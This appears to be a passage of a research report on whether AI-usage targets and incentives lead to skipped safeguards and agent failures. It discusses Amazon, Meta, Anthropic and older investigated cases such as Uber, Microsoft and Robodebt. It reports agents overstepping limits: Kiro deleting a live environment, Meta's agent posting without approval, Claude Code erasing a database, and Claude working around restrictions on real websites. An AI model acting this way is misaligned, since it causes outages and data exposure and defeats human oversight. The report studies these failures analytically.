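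Heavy AI use creates extra work for colleagues. In the JetBrains survey, 55% of those who answered the question had handled material from colleagues that they suspected AI had written, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Reviewers at the company that doubled its output had a more severe version of this problem. A token count would not include the time colleagues spend on this work.

### KiroRank and MeshClaw at Amazon

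No comparable study covers the large technology companies, but journalists have reported employees gaming the metrics at two of them. Amazon employees built KiroRank, a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by their AI use. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing*, citing a Financial Times story, reported that some employees set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb it. Several admitted to 404 Media, a technology news site, that they had cheated. One did so after management said the employee wasn't using AI enough.

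Amazon shut down the KiroRank leaderboard on May 29, 2026. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that its creators had good intentions but that it had raised costs. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," he said, according to heise. The official announcement gave another reason, that KiroRank had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. Amazon told Fortune that the leaderboard was a test version that only some employees used, and that the company discourages using token counts to measure developers' productivity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We may be flying blind’*).

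Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* also quotes a spokesperson as saying that Amazon does not require teams to use AI tools or treat usage as a performance metric. This is compatible with the company-wide goal of 80% weekly use among developers, but an employee whose manager complains about low use may see little difference between a goal and a requirement.

The goal requires a developer to use AI only once a week, and the people who cheated on KiroRank did far more than that. Some may have feared their managers, and others seem to have enjoyed the contest, since many comments on the shutdown announcement asked for the leaderboard to return. People can therefore game usage metrics without any bonus or formal target, and removing those may not stop them.

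Amazon employees also inflated their AI usage figures with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents. These agents can start a code deployment, sort email and work in applications such as Slack, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. "Some people are just using MeshClaw to maximise their token usage," an employee told the Financial Times. Another said tracking created "perverse incentives".

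MeshClaw resembles the refund agent much more than MedTech's assistant did. Retail Gazette's *Amazon staff reportedly use internal AI tool to inflate usage metrics* (2026) reported that some employees raised concerns about MeshClaw's security. Amazon replied that the tool helped thousands of employees automate repetitive tasks every day and that the company was committed to the "safe, secure and responsible" development and use of generative AI.

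The reports do not describe what access the agents had while they worked on pointless tasks. An employee who only wants to use up tokens doesn't need to give an agent access to anything important, and may choose a harmless job such as summarizing old documents repeatedly. But an agent uses few tokens while it waits for approval, so anyone who wants it to run all night has a reason to turn approval requests off, and may forget to turn them back on before giving it real work.

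### Meta's Claudeonomics

A Meta employee independently built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude, as Munis (2026) reported in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*. It tracked token use by more than 85,000 employees and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". They used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user used 281 billion, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. That is about 400 times the average. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a software newsletter, estimated that the tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices. Meta probably pays much less, but its bill could still exceed $100 million, according to the newsletter.

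High use alone doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because use also varied enormously at JetBrains, which had no spending target. The work itself is better evidence. Meta employees could read one another's prompts, and The Pragmatic Engineer reported that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work. Some left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Others told agents to make meaningless code changes, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta’s Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026).

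Meaningless code changes by agents are a worse form of padding than repeated questions. Reviewing them takes up the time of people who may already have twice their former workload, and if they skip review, any of them could introduce a flaw into the company's code. It isn't clear from the reports whether any of this code reached production.

The leaderboard disappeared within days of the first press report, in April 2026. The Pragmatic Engineer wrote that Meta had abolished it after a backlash, but a company spokesperson said the employee who created it had chosen to take it down.

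Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that "you get the behavior that you create the incentive for". But he also thinks most people won't try something new without an incentive. MedTech's experience supports both points, since its quota brought in many new users and a lot of padding.

### Why breaches are hard to study this way

None of these researchers set out to measure breaches. The MedTech study is strong evidence about how people respond to a quota, but its assistant could only answer questions, so it is little evidence about agents that can move money or delete data. The company that doubled its output is a closer match, because its reviewers were checking code for a live service. People there checked a smaller share of the work, but the evidence doesn't show whether attackers gained anything from it.

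A company could test the connection by lowering its target for agent use in some teams before others, as MedTech did by accident, and comparing the results. But counting breaches would probably not work. If each of 42 teams ran one agent with the 2% yearly risk from the earlier example, the company should expect less than one breach a year in total. Even if the higher target doubled the risk, the researchers would need many years to notice.

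Permissions and checks would be much easier to count. The company could record how many agents ran on broad credentials, how often employees turned off approval requests, and how many hostile test emails succeeded. If a usage target made people careless, these numbers could differ between the two groups of teams within a few months, even without a real attack.

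## Agent incidents at Amazon, Meta and AI labs: did pressure cause them?

No company is known to have run such a test, so the evidence on real failures comes from individual incidents. For each incident, it helps to ask which reward was in force, which check was missing or skipped, who granted the permissions, and what connects the reward to the missing check. That connection is the hardest to establish. It is documented if a company's records or an investigation show that someone skipped a check because of a reward. More often, employees allege the connection, or observers infer it because a target and a failure came close together.

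### The Kiro outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, let the AI agent Kiro make changes to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the live setup it was working on. The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected parts of mainland China. Engadget relayed this account from the Financial Times, which cited four people familiar with the matter. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a reasonable way to fix a test copy, but in production it leaves customers without the service until the rebuild is finished.

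Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved but calls this a coincidence. In its published reply, Amazon said the event affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a user or program takes on) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with an engineer working by hand.

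Kiro got its permissions from the engineer operating it, whose access was broader than expected. Amazon did not explain in its reply who set up the role, or whether anyone chose the broad permissions to save time.

Two checks should have stopped the deletion. Kiro asks for authorization by default, and its changes normally need sign-off from two people, according to a report by The Verge excerpted in Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. The broad role may explain how the change got past the two-person sign-off, but it doesn't explain how it got past the authorization step. Either somebody approved the deletion, or somebody had set Kiro to act without asking. AWS told The Stack that users configure which actions Kiro can take, so either is possible. A senior AWS employee, who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", told the Financial Times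 that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that Kiro had been set to act without asking.

Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI every week, but the link between this goal and the outage is inferred from timing. None of the employees quoted said that the engineers were trying to meet the goal, and a developer could meet it without using Kiro on production systems. The goal may have made it seem normal to give Kiro any job that came up, but an engineer who wants to fix a fault quickly has a reason to use Kiro anyway.

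A similar accident happened to an engineer who had no apparent usage target and seems to have relied on an agent because it was convenient. Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when it erased the live system, including a database with years of course data. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which system was real. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He later wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed the safety checks by letting it make and carry out the changes from start to finish.

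Amazon's comparison with other tools also has some support. A more serious AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and disrupted services including Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. Conventional automation can therefore do more damage than Kiro did, but unlike Kiro, it doesn't generate its own plan to delete something when an engineer asks for a repair.

Several employees told the Financial Times that the Kiro outage was at least the second recent disruption involving Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It also told the newspaper that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out an internal failure. A second case would make it harder to treat the first as one engineer's bad luck. Outsiders can't easily check whether there was one, because AWS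 publishes only about one full account of an incident a year, according to The Stack.

### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's online store had much larger failures a few months later. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents in one week, a count from the Financial Times. On March 2, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On March 5, the website and app failed for nearly six hours, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. The order figures come from NDTV, which took them from a Business Insider report on internal documents.

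The company then asked a large group of engineers to attend a weekly operations meeting that is normally optional. Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes the meeting's briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" with features including a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure spread widely, and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note listed several contributing factors, including new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

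Someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, according to Roytburg. The deletion is hard to interpret, since they may have removed the reference because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

The note is still the best evidence that AI contributed to the outages, because Amazon wrote it for its engineers, not the public. But it gives more reason to blame immature safeguards than rewards. The passages quoted in the press don't mention usage goals, deadlines, or anyone being too rushed to check a change.

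Amazon said publicly that the meeting reviewed a few unrelated outages from one week, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake have a broader effect than it should have. Amazon also said that none of the outages involved AI-written code or AWS.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who changes a setting on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change, even though the AI wrote no code. Amazon's denial also covers about a week in March, whereas the trend in the internal documents went back to the third quarter of 2025, so the denial and the note could both be right.

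The two largest outages also had different causes, according to the internal documents. NDTV reports that Amazon's AI assistant, Q, partly triggered the March 2 outage. This is presumably the case involving the wiki, though neither source confirms it. The March 5 outage happened after someone put a change into production without formal documentation and approval, and NDTV reports no AI involvement. Amazon lost about fifty times as many orders in that outage as in the March 2 one.

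AI had no known part in the clearest case of a missing check. This fits Amazon's view that the incidents were ordinary control errors. It also partly fits the first view, because people in a hurry to deliver often skip approvals. The reports don't explain why the check was missing or identify who had permission to make the change alone. The team may have faced a deadline or been used to working without approval, or the rules may not have required approval for that kind of change.

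### How often AI-assisted changes fail

Amazon also told The Register that it had seen no "compelling evidence" that incidents were more common with AI tools. It repeated this claim after the March outages but supplied no data, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*.

Counting the incidents that involved AI cannot show whether AI raised the risk, because the count also depends on how many changes involve AI. For illustration, if half of all changes at Amazon involved AI and AI made no difference to the risk, there would be a 31% chance that at most one of four incidents involved AI. If AI doubled the risk of each change, the chance would be 11%. One incident in four is therefore only mild evidence against a doubling. Amazon could get much better evidence by comparing failure rates for similar changes made with and without AI over a whole year.

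Outside figures are less favorable to AI tools. Nolan cites CodeRabbit's analysis of 470 open-source pull requests, in which AI-authored code had about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code. Apiiro reported that developers using AI introduced roughly ten times as many security issues. CodeRabbit sells code review and Apiiro sells security software, so both gain from such findings. They also counted flaws in code, most of which never cause an incident, while Amazon was talking about incidents.

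### Layoffs as a rival explanation

Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that their units were dealing with more "Sev2" incidents each day because of job cuts. A Sev2 is a problem that needs a rapid response to prevent an outage. The company laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages.

The dates slightly support Amazon's denial. If the trend began in the third quarter of 2025, it started before the October layoffs, though after Kiro's launch in July. The layoffs could still have made it worse, even without AI, because a smaller team has fewer people who know how an old system works and fewer who are free to review a change.

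However, layoffs and AI may not be fully separate causes. In a June 2025 memo, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that efficiency gains from AI would let the company operate with fewer employees. After the October cuts, he said the reasons were culture and overly fast growth, but another Amazon memo about the same cuts cited the need to adapt to "transformative technology", as Roytburg reports. If managers cut staff because they expected AI to do the work, the layoffs were a kind of cost target, and the outages would partly support the first view. If they were correcting years of overhiring, the layoffs would be a competing explanation for the outages.

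James Gosling, who created the Java programming language, has argued something like the first version. According to a daily.dev summary of The Register's article, he blamed short-sighted decisions about return on investment and layoffs in teams that critical infrastructure depended on. This is an informed opinion, with no figures to support it.

Amazon could test whether layoffs or AI tools were the main cause of its incidents by comparing teams. If it was layoffs, incidents should have risen most in the teams that lost the most people, even if they used little AI. If it was AI tools, incidents should have risen most among heavy users, including those in teams that lost nobody. Amazon tracks AI use and presumably knows which teams it cut, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

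### What Amazon employees allege

Some employees do blame pressure. Denny, an Amazon worker, told The Guardian that "this pressure to use [AI] has resulted in worse quality code" and more work for everyone. Several workers said the company pressed them to try a large number of AI tools, many of which colleagues had built hastily at internal hackathons. Denny called them "half-baked" and had to spend time vetting them.

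Dina, a software developer in New York, said that management strongly encouraged using AI to speed up development, but that she and many of her colleagues didn't feel much faster. People Matters, which also drew on the Guardian interviews, reported that much of her job had become fixing Kiro's mistakes. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had become so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

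These allegations support part of the first view, since they describe pressure for speed and a decline in care. But Denny and Dina both describe people spending time catching bad output, rather than skipping checks. The engineer who described missing reviews blamed reliance on the tools and did not mention a target. None of the three linked their complaint to Kiro's deletion in December or the outages in March. Unhappy employees are also more likely to talk to reporters, so a few interviews cannot show how common such experiences are.

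The March outages alarmed some outside experts too. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant and research fellow at King's College London, said in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) that he had no objection to deploying AI, only to "speed for its own sake". He warned that a company moving too quickly could miss safety checks and suffer long outages or lose data, but he offered no evidence that haste had caused the March outages.

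### Meta's data exposure of March 2026

The incident at Meta began when an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyze it. Meta described the agent as similar to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent with few built-in limits, but running in a "secure development environment". The Information, which saw an internal incident report, reported that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Only the engineer was supposed to see the answer, according to The Verge's account in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*.

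The advice was wrong, and another employee followed it. This made systems containing sensitive company and user data accessible to employees who had no right to see them. The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, or more than two according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its scale. It confirmed the incident, said that nobody had mishandled user data, and told Axios that it had no evidence of any employee accessing the data (*Welcome to the AI agent arms race*).

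At least two checks failed or were missing. Nothing stopped the agent from posting before the engineer approved its answer, and nobody caught the error in the advice before the second employee acted on it. Requiring a colleague to confirm any change that opens sensitive data to more people might have been a third safeguard, but the published accounts don't establish whether Meta had such a rule.

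The agent needed only permission to post on a forum, and the reports don't identify who gave it that. The employee who followed its advice had the access needed to expose the data. A narrow credential like the one that would have protected the refund shop would therefore have helped little, unless it also stopped the agent from posting. The agent caused harm much as a chatbot would, by giving a person bad advice. The wiki incident at Amazon happened the same way, so a human in the loop is a weak safeguard if that person assumes the AI is right.

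Meta had made "AI-driven impact" a core expectation for 2026, so employees had an incentive to use AI at the time. The engineer may have used an agent on a colleague's question partly to have something to mention in a review. But that is a guess based on timing, and nobody quoted in these reports alleges it. The engineer may simply have wanted to help a colleague quickly. The performance criterion might also have encouraged the employee who followed the advice to trust AI, but so would a long run of good answers from the same tool.

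Competition is another possible source of pressure. Axios reported that Anthropic, Nvidia and other companies were hurrying to release rivals or companions to OpenClaw, and quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "every single company" needs an OpenClaw strategy. This is good evidence of a race among firms that sell agents, but weaker evidence of competitive pressure behind Meta's tool, which was for internal use.

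Nick Durkin, chief technology officer of Harness, which sells tools for managing software releases, told Axios that the engineering teams using AI most aggressively were having more deployment failures and security incidents. If he is right, those teams may be releasing more software, with each release as safe as before. The article doesn't give the figures needed to compare the rate of failures and incidents per release.

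### Incidents inside AI labs

AI developers have the most expertise in how agents behave, so their failures are a useful test of the view that immature tools are to blame. In August 2026, Meta became the third major AI lab, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to admit that its agents had gone rogue (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). The admission came one day after Meta launched a product called Muse Code, but the date of an admission is poor evidence of when the incidents happened or what caused them.

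Anthropic described a wider set of cases in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During testing and internal use, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it took about two months to detect and report one of the cases.

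Anthropic itself had given the model live internet access. The missing safeguard was a barrier between the tests and the outside world, such as imitation websites on a closed network. Tests on imitations are safer but less realistic, so a lab may learn less from them about how an agent will behave for customers. Live access therefore had a legitimate reason besides saving time. The slow monitoring is harder to defend. In at least one case, it took two months for anyone to notice what the model had done, and realistic tests don't require that delay.

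No documented evidence links these events to a bonus, a launch date or a usage target at Anthropic. The company competes with other labs to release models, and this pressure may have affected how carefully it set up its tests, but that is an inference from its general situation. The model's tendency to work around restrictions is more direct evidence for the third view, because this fault would remain even without deadlines.

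Some of these incidents also happened during evaluations, which help labs vet models before giving them to customers. An agent's misbehavior in a test gives its developer useful information, provided that the test can't harm anyone else. After its investigation, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This suggests that live access had been a choice, and that the company was willing to make its tests somewhat less realistic once it knew what the agents had been doing.

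## Earlier cases in which the role of incentives was investigated

Outsiders know most of these agent incidents only from press reports and company statements. Some older failures have much fuller records because official investigators questioned staff and obtained internal documents. These failures involved a self-driving test car, an email service and a welfare program rather than agents built on language models, but in each case an organization ran a powerful system that lacked a safeguard, and investigators tried to find out why.

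### Uber's fatal test-car crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

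The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it disregarded her earlier positions after each change, so it never predicted her path correctly. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to make an emergency stop if that would only reduce the severity of a crash, not prevent it. The design relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in, but she was looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

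The car, a Volvo, also had a factory-fitted braking system. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. But it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the systems so that both could run together. As with the narrow credential at the refund shop, the safer option was available but took more work. However, the NTSB attributed the original decision to disable Volvo's system to technical complexities, and did not find that Uber had skipped the work to save time.

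The evidence about staffing is more direct. Until the fall of 2017, each car carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that this let it increase the number of test vehicles, and that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for the driver to do. With one operator per car, the same staff can do about twice as many hours of testing. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. Uber's explanation therefore links the loss of that safeguard to its goal of doing more testing.

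Even so, the goal may not have been the main reason Uber dropped the second operator. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the company did so partly because "everything was going so well". This resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA more than a response to a reward.

Supervision was weak too. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Operators were supposed to be fired for using a phone while driving, but Uber fired nine of them and retrained the rest. The self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in safety management, so one person was responsible for both running the tests and judging their risks.

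The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight as contributing factors, and traced both to an "inadequate safety culture". The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. None of the 19 findings mentions a bonus, a milestone or a deadline.

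### What Uber's staff alleged

The claims about rewards at Uber's self-driving unit come mainly from current and former employees. Business Insider interviewed seven of them in 2018 and read internal emails. Several said the unit gave bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not anyone had tested carefully. One former engineer described a "whatever it takes" attitude to earning a "huge bonus". Uber replied that only a few people had received milestone bonuses and that it had recently stopped paying them.

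According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the operators' own bonus depended instead on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and the operator in the crash had earned it for the last quarter of 2017. These criteria did not reward miles driven or specifically reward watching the road. Uber's internal audit after the crash recommended revising the operators' performance measures "while incentivizing safety".

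Employees also told Business Insider that the unit's leaders feared Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would shut the unit down, and wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride. In November 2017 a product manager circulated a document allowing only one "bad experience" per ride in a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. Employees suspected the two events were connected, because a car that reacts to fewer things gives a gentler ride.

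The email gave a safety reason. Sudden maneuvers could endanger other drivers, and the engineers expected the operator to handle real emergencies. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned maneuver may be reasonable in a system that still gives false alarms. Two days is also a short time to decide on such a change, so the engineers may have been planning it before the document arrived. The link between the demonstration and the braking change is therefore inferred from timing, as is the link between Amazon's usage goal and the Kiro outage, but here internal emails support the dates.

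Uber conceded part of the argument in a safety report quoted by Business Insider, where it acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". One such measure was how far a car drove without human help. An operator who takes the wheel at the first sign of trouble lowers that figure, so a team that wants a good figure may prefer operators who wait. This can't explain what the operator did in Tempe, because she wasn't watching the road. The wish for more miles more plausibly explains the decision to leave her alone in the car.

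Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, emailed the head of the unit, Eric Meyhofer, and six other executives and lawyers. He warned that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that operators kept their jobs after repeated mistakes, The Information reported. Uber's decision to retrain nine operators who had used their phones gives that complaint some support. Miller also wanted more than one operator in each car, and thought Uber could cut its test fleet by as much as 85% and still collect the safety data it needed, according to Smart Cities Dive. If he was right about the fleet, most of the extra driving exposed the public to risk for little benefit.

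Executives could hardly have reorganized the program in five days, but they could have grounded the cars. Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* relays a New York Times finding that some employees had already been worried about the move to a single operator. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, and let any employee request a halt to testing over a safety concern.

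### Microsoft's security culture

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The hackers used a stolen signing key to forge the digital tokens that show a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but put this off after running into difficulties while strengthening its key systems. These details come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US government body of officials and industry experts that studied major cyberattacks.

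After interviewing the company, the board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It found that a series of the company's decisions pointed to a culture that gave low priority to security investment and rigorous risk management. The board advised Microsoft's leaders to consider postponing new features until security had improved substantially, so that the two would not compete for resources. This advice rests on the same assumption as the two-task model, that delivery and security draw on the same effort.

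There is strong evidence of neglect but much weaker evidence of what caused it. The board does not connect the neglect with bonuses, promotions or a launch date in its main conclusions. Microsoft also did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key, so nobody could trace the theft to a particular decision to save time or money.

The record does show one commercial incentive, which came from charging extra for detailed logs of who had opened which mailbox. The State Department discovered the break-in through such a log, which it had only because it paid for a premium license. Charging for logs isn't unreasonable in itself, since storing them costs money, but it gave Microsoft a reason to leave a safeguard out of its cheaper products. Customers without the log were less likely to notice an intruder. The board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs as standard at no extra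 charge.

The news organization ProPublica published a more direct allegation about motives in June 2024. Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security engineer, said that in 2016 he found a weakness in a product that lets employees use one login for many programs. An attacker who had already broken into a company's own servers could exploit it to forge tokens and enter the company's cloud accounts. Harris wanted Microsoft to warn customers and suggest turning off a convenient login feature. He said product managers resisted, partly because the publicity could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning government cloud contracts. Russian hackers later used the weakness in the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which came to light in December 2020, a few months after Harris left Microsoft.

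Microsoft replied that protecting customers was its highest priority, that the issue had gone through several reviews, and that its assessment had matched the industry consensus. Its reviewers had a genuine technical argument, because the attack worked only after an intruder had extensive control of a customer's server. Harris's account of the managers' motives remains an allegation by a former employee, and the board reviewed a different attack. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified, and the company tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security.

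### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt gives much better evidence about the effects of a cost target. It was the popular name for a program, begun in 2015, in which the Australian government used computers to find welfare recipients it had supposedly overpaid. The program used a simple calculation rather than AI. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits.

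Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Her yearly income was A$26,000, so the calculation gave her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing. She would appear to have hidden A$13,000 of income, and the government would demand repayment of benefits she was entitled to. Previously, staff had often checked such discrepancies with employers before raising a debt. Under the new scheme, the recipient had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Leaving out the staff checks made the program cheap to run on a large scale.

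A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that ministers had approved the scheme as a budget measure expected to save more than A$1 billion. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that raising debts by averaging income was inconsistent with the law. An early briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, noted that the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal sent to the cabinet stated that it would not. The commission found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected this finding.

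The commission also criticized the program's haste and how far public servants had gone to please ministers "on a quest for savings". A law firm gave the government draft advice in 2018 that the averaging was unlawful. Officials left it in draft, and the scheme ran for more than another year, until a recipient's court case forced the government to concede that the averaging was unlawful. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had to refund or cancel them.

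In this case, investigators documented each step by which a savings target led to debts going unchecked. Ministers wanted savings, the savings depended on not verifying each debt, and officials kept the legal problem from the people who had to approve the plan. None of this required personal bonuses. The reported savings were also misleading, because debts that people did not owe counted as savings until a court examined them.

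### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

There is less evidence on commercial AI agents. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologized, admitting that its assessment had not adequately considered all relevant factors and that the jobs were not redundant.

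This was poor vetting of a business case rather than a security breach, as nobody reported that the bot had leaked data or exceeded its permissions. The union had an interest in its version of events, and no official investigator has published a report on how the bank made its forecast. Still, the bank's admission shows that a large company was ready to remove experienced staff before establishing that an AI system could do their work. The result could have been worse if the bank had checked the bot's security as loosely as its workload, but nothing in the public record indicates that it did.

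### Who warned and who could stop the project

In each case, the people who wanted the project to go ahead bore little of the risk. A pedestrian died in Uber's test, Microsoft's customers lost their emails, and welfare recipients had to repay money they did not owe. The refund shop has some reason to be careful even if nobody rewards security, because it would lose its own money to a fraudster. A company whose agent handles other people's medical records has less reason, unless a breach would bring lawsuits or drive customers away.

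Miller, Harris and the department's lawyers all raised concerns before the damage occurred or became public, but none of them could stop the projects. The executives, product managers and ministers who could have stopped them wanted them to succeed. Robodebt ended through a court case, and the bank backed down after the union went to a tribunal. In both disputes, someone outside the organization could demand an answer. The bank's reversal took only about a month, perhaps because 45 jobs were a small matter for it, while ministers would have had to give up a billion-dollar saving.

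The lawyers' warning was also easier to act on than Miller's. It answered one question, whether averaging was legal, and a minister who saw the answer would have known what to do. Miller's email covered training, staffing, discipline and the size of the fleet, so an executive could agree with half of it and still not be sure whether to stop testing that week.

### Why failures alone can mislead

Investigators study projects that failed and rarely those that met their deadlines under the same pressure and harmed no one, so their reports can make pressure look more dangerous than it is. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 projects have tight deadlines and that 2% of projects fail, whatever their deadlines. Investigators would find a tight deadline in 18 of the 20 failures, or 90%, even though deadlines made no difference. If tight deadlines doubled the risk from 1% to 2%, investigators would find one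 in 18 of 19 failures, or 95%. They could hardly distinguish these two cases by studying only failures, even if they investigated every one perfectly.

Hindsight also makes warnings look more reliable. Most large projects probably have someone who thinks they are moving too fast, but nobody publishes that person's warnings when nothing goes wrong. Miller's warning deserves attention because it was specific and the NTSB's evidence supports parts of it, not simply because a crash followed.

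Comparisons with organizations that did not fail can help clarify the role of incentives. The Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed other large cloud companies and found they had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Those companies also compete for customers and release new features, so commercial pressure evidently doesn't make such neglect inevitable. But the board investigated Microsoft because of a break-in, and it might have found different gaps at the other companies if it had examined them as closely.

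A company can also look for missing safeguards before anyone gets hurt, if it records its checks as well as its failures. Uber knew that it had caught 18 operators using their phones, but it couldn't tell the NTSB how often it had checked. The problem was probably rare if managers had reviewed 10,000 shifts, but it was an emergency if they had reviewed only 50.

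## Do deployment sign-offs work?

Miller, Harris and the lawyers who advised on Robodebt could warn about a project but couldn't stop it. A sign-off gives a named person the power to stop a system before it goes live. Companies already use such approvals for ordinary software, where they have a reputation for slowing work down without preventing failures.

### A sign-off for the refund agent

At the refund shop, a sign-off would begin with an inventory entry. Before the agent gets a credential, the engineer records its purpose, the model it runs on and the systems it can reach. The entry also names an owner, who is accountable for the agent as long as it runs. The head of customer service is a better choice than the product manager, because she benefits from the saving and he may soon move on to another launch.

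In the next step, which covers permissions, the engineer writes that the agent will read email from strangers, and the administrator writes that its credential can refund any sum to any account. In the original story, each of them knew only one of these facts. This step would probably have helped the most, because anyone who reads both lines together can see the problem.

The engineer then attaches her test results, including how often hostile emails succeeded and which model and credential she tested. The security engineer, who is outside the launching team and doesn't share its deadline, makes the decision. She may refuse or approve with conditions such as the $100 cap and a rule that a clerk must handle any refund to a new account.

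Her approval expires after six months, or earlier if the shop changes the model or the permissions. An expiry date is useful because attackers improve even when the agent stays the same. The credential needs to stop working on that date, or people will treat the date as a reminder they can ignore. The owner should therefore get a warning well before the holiday season.

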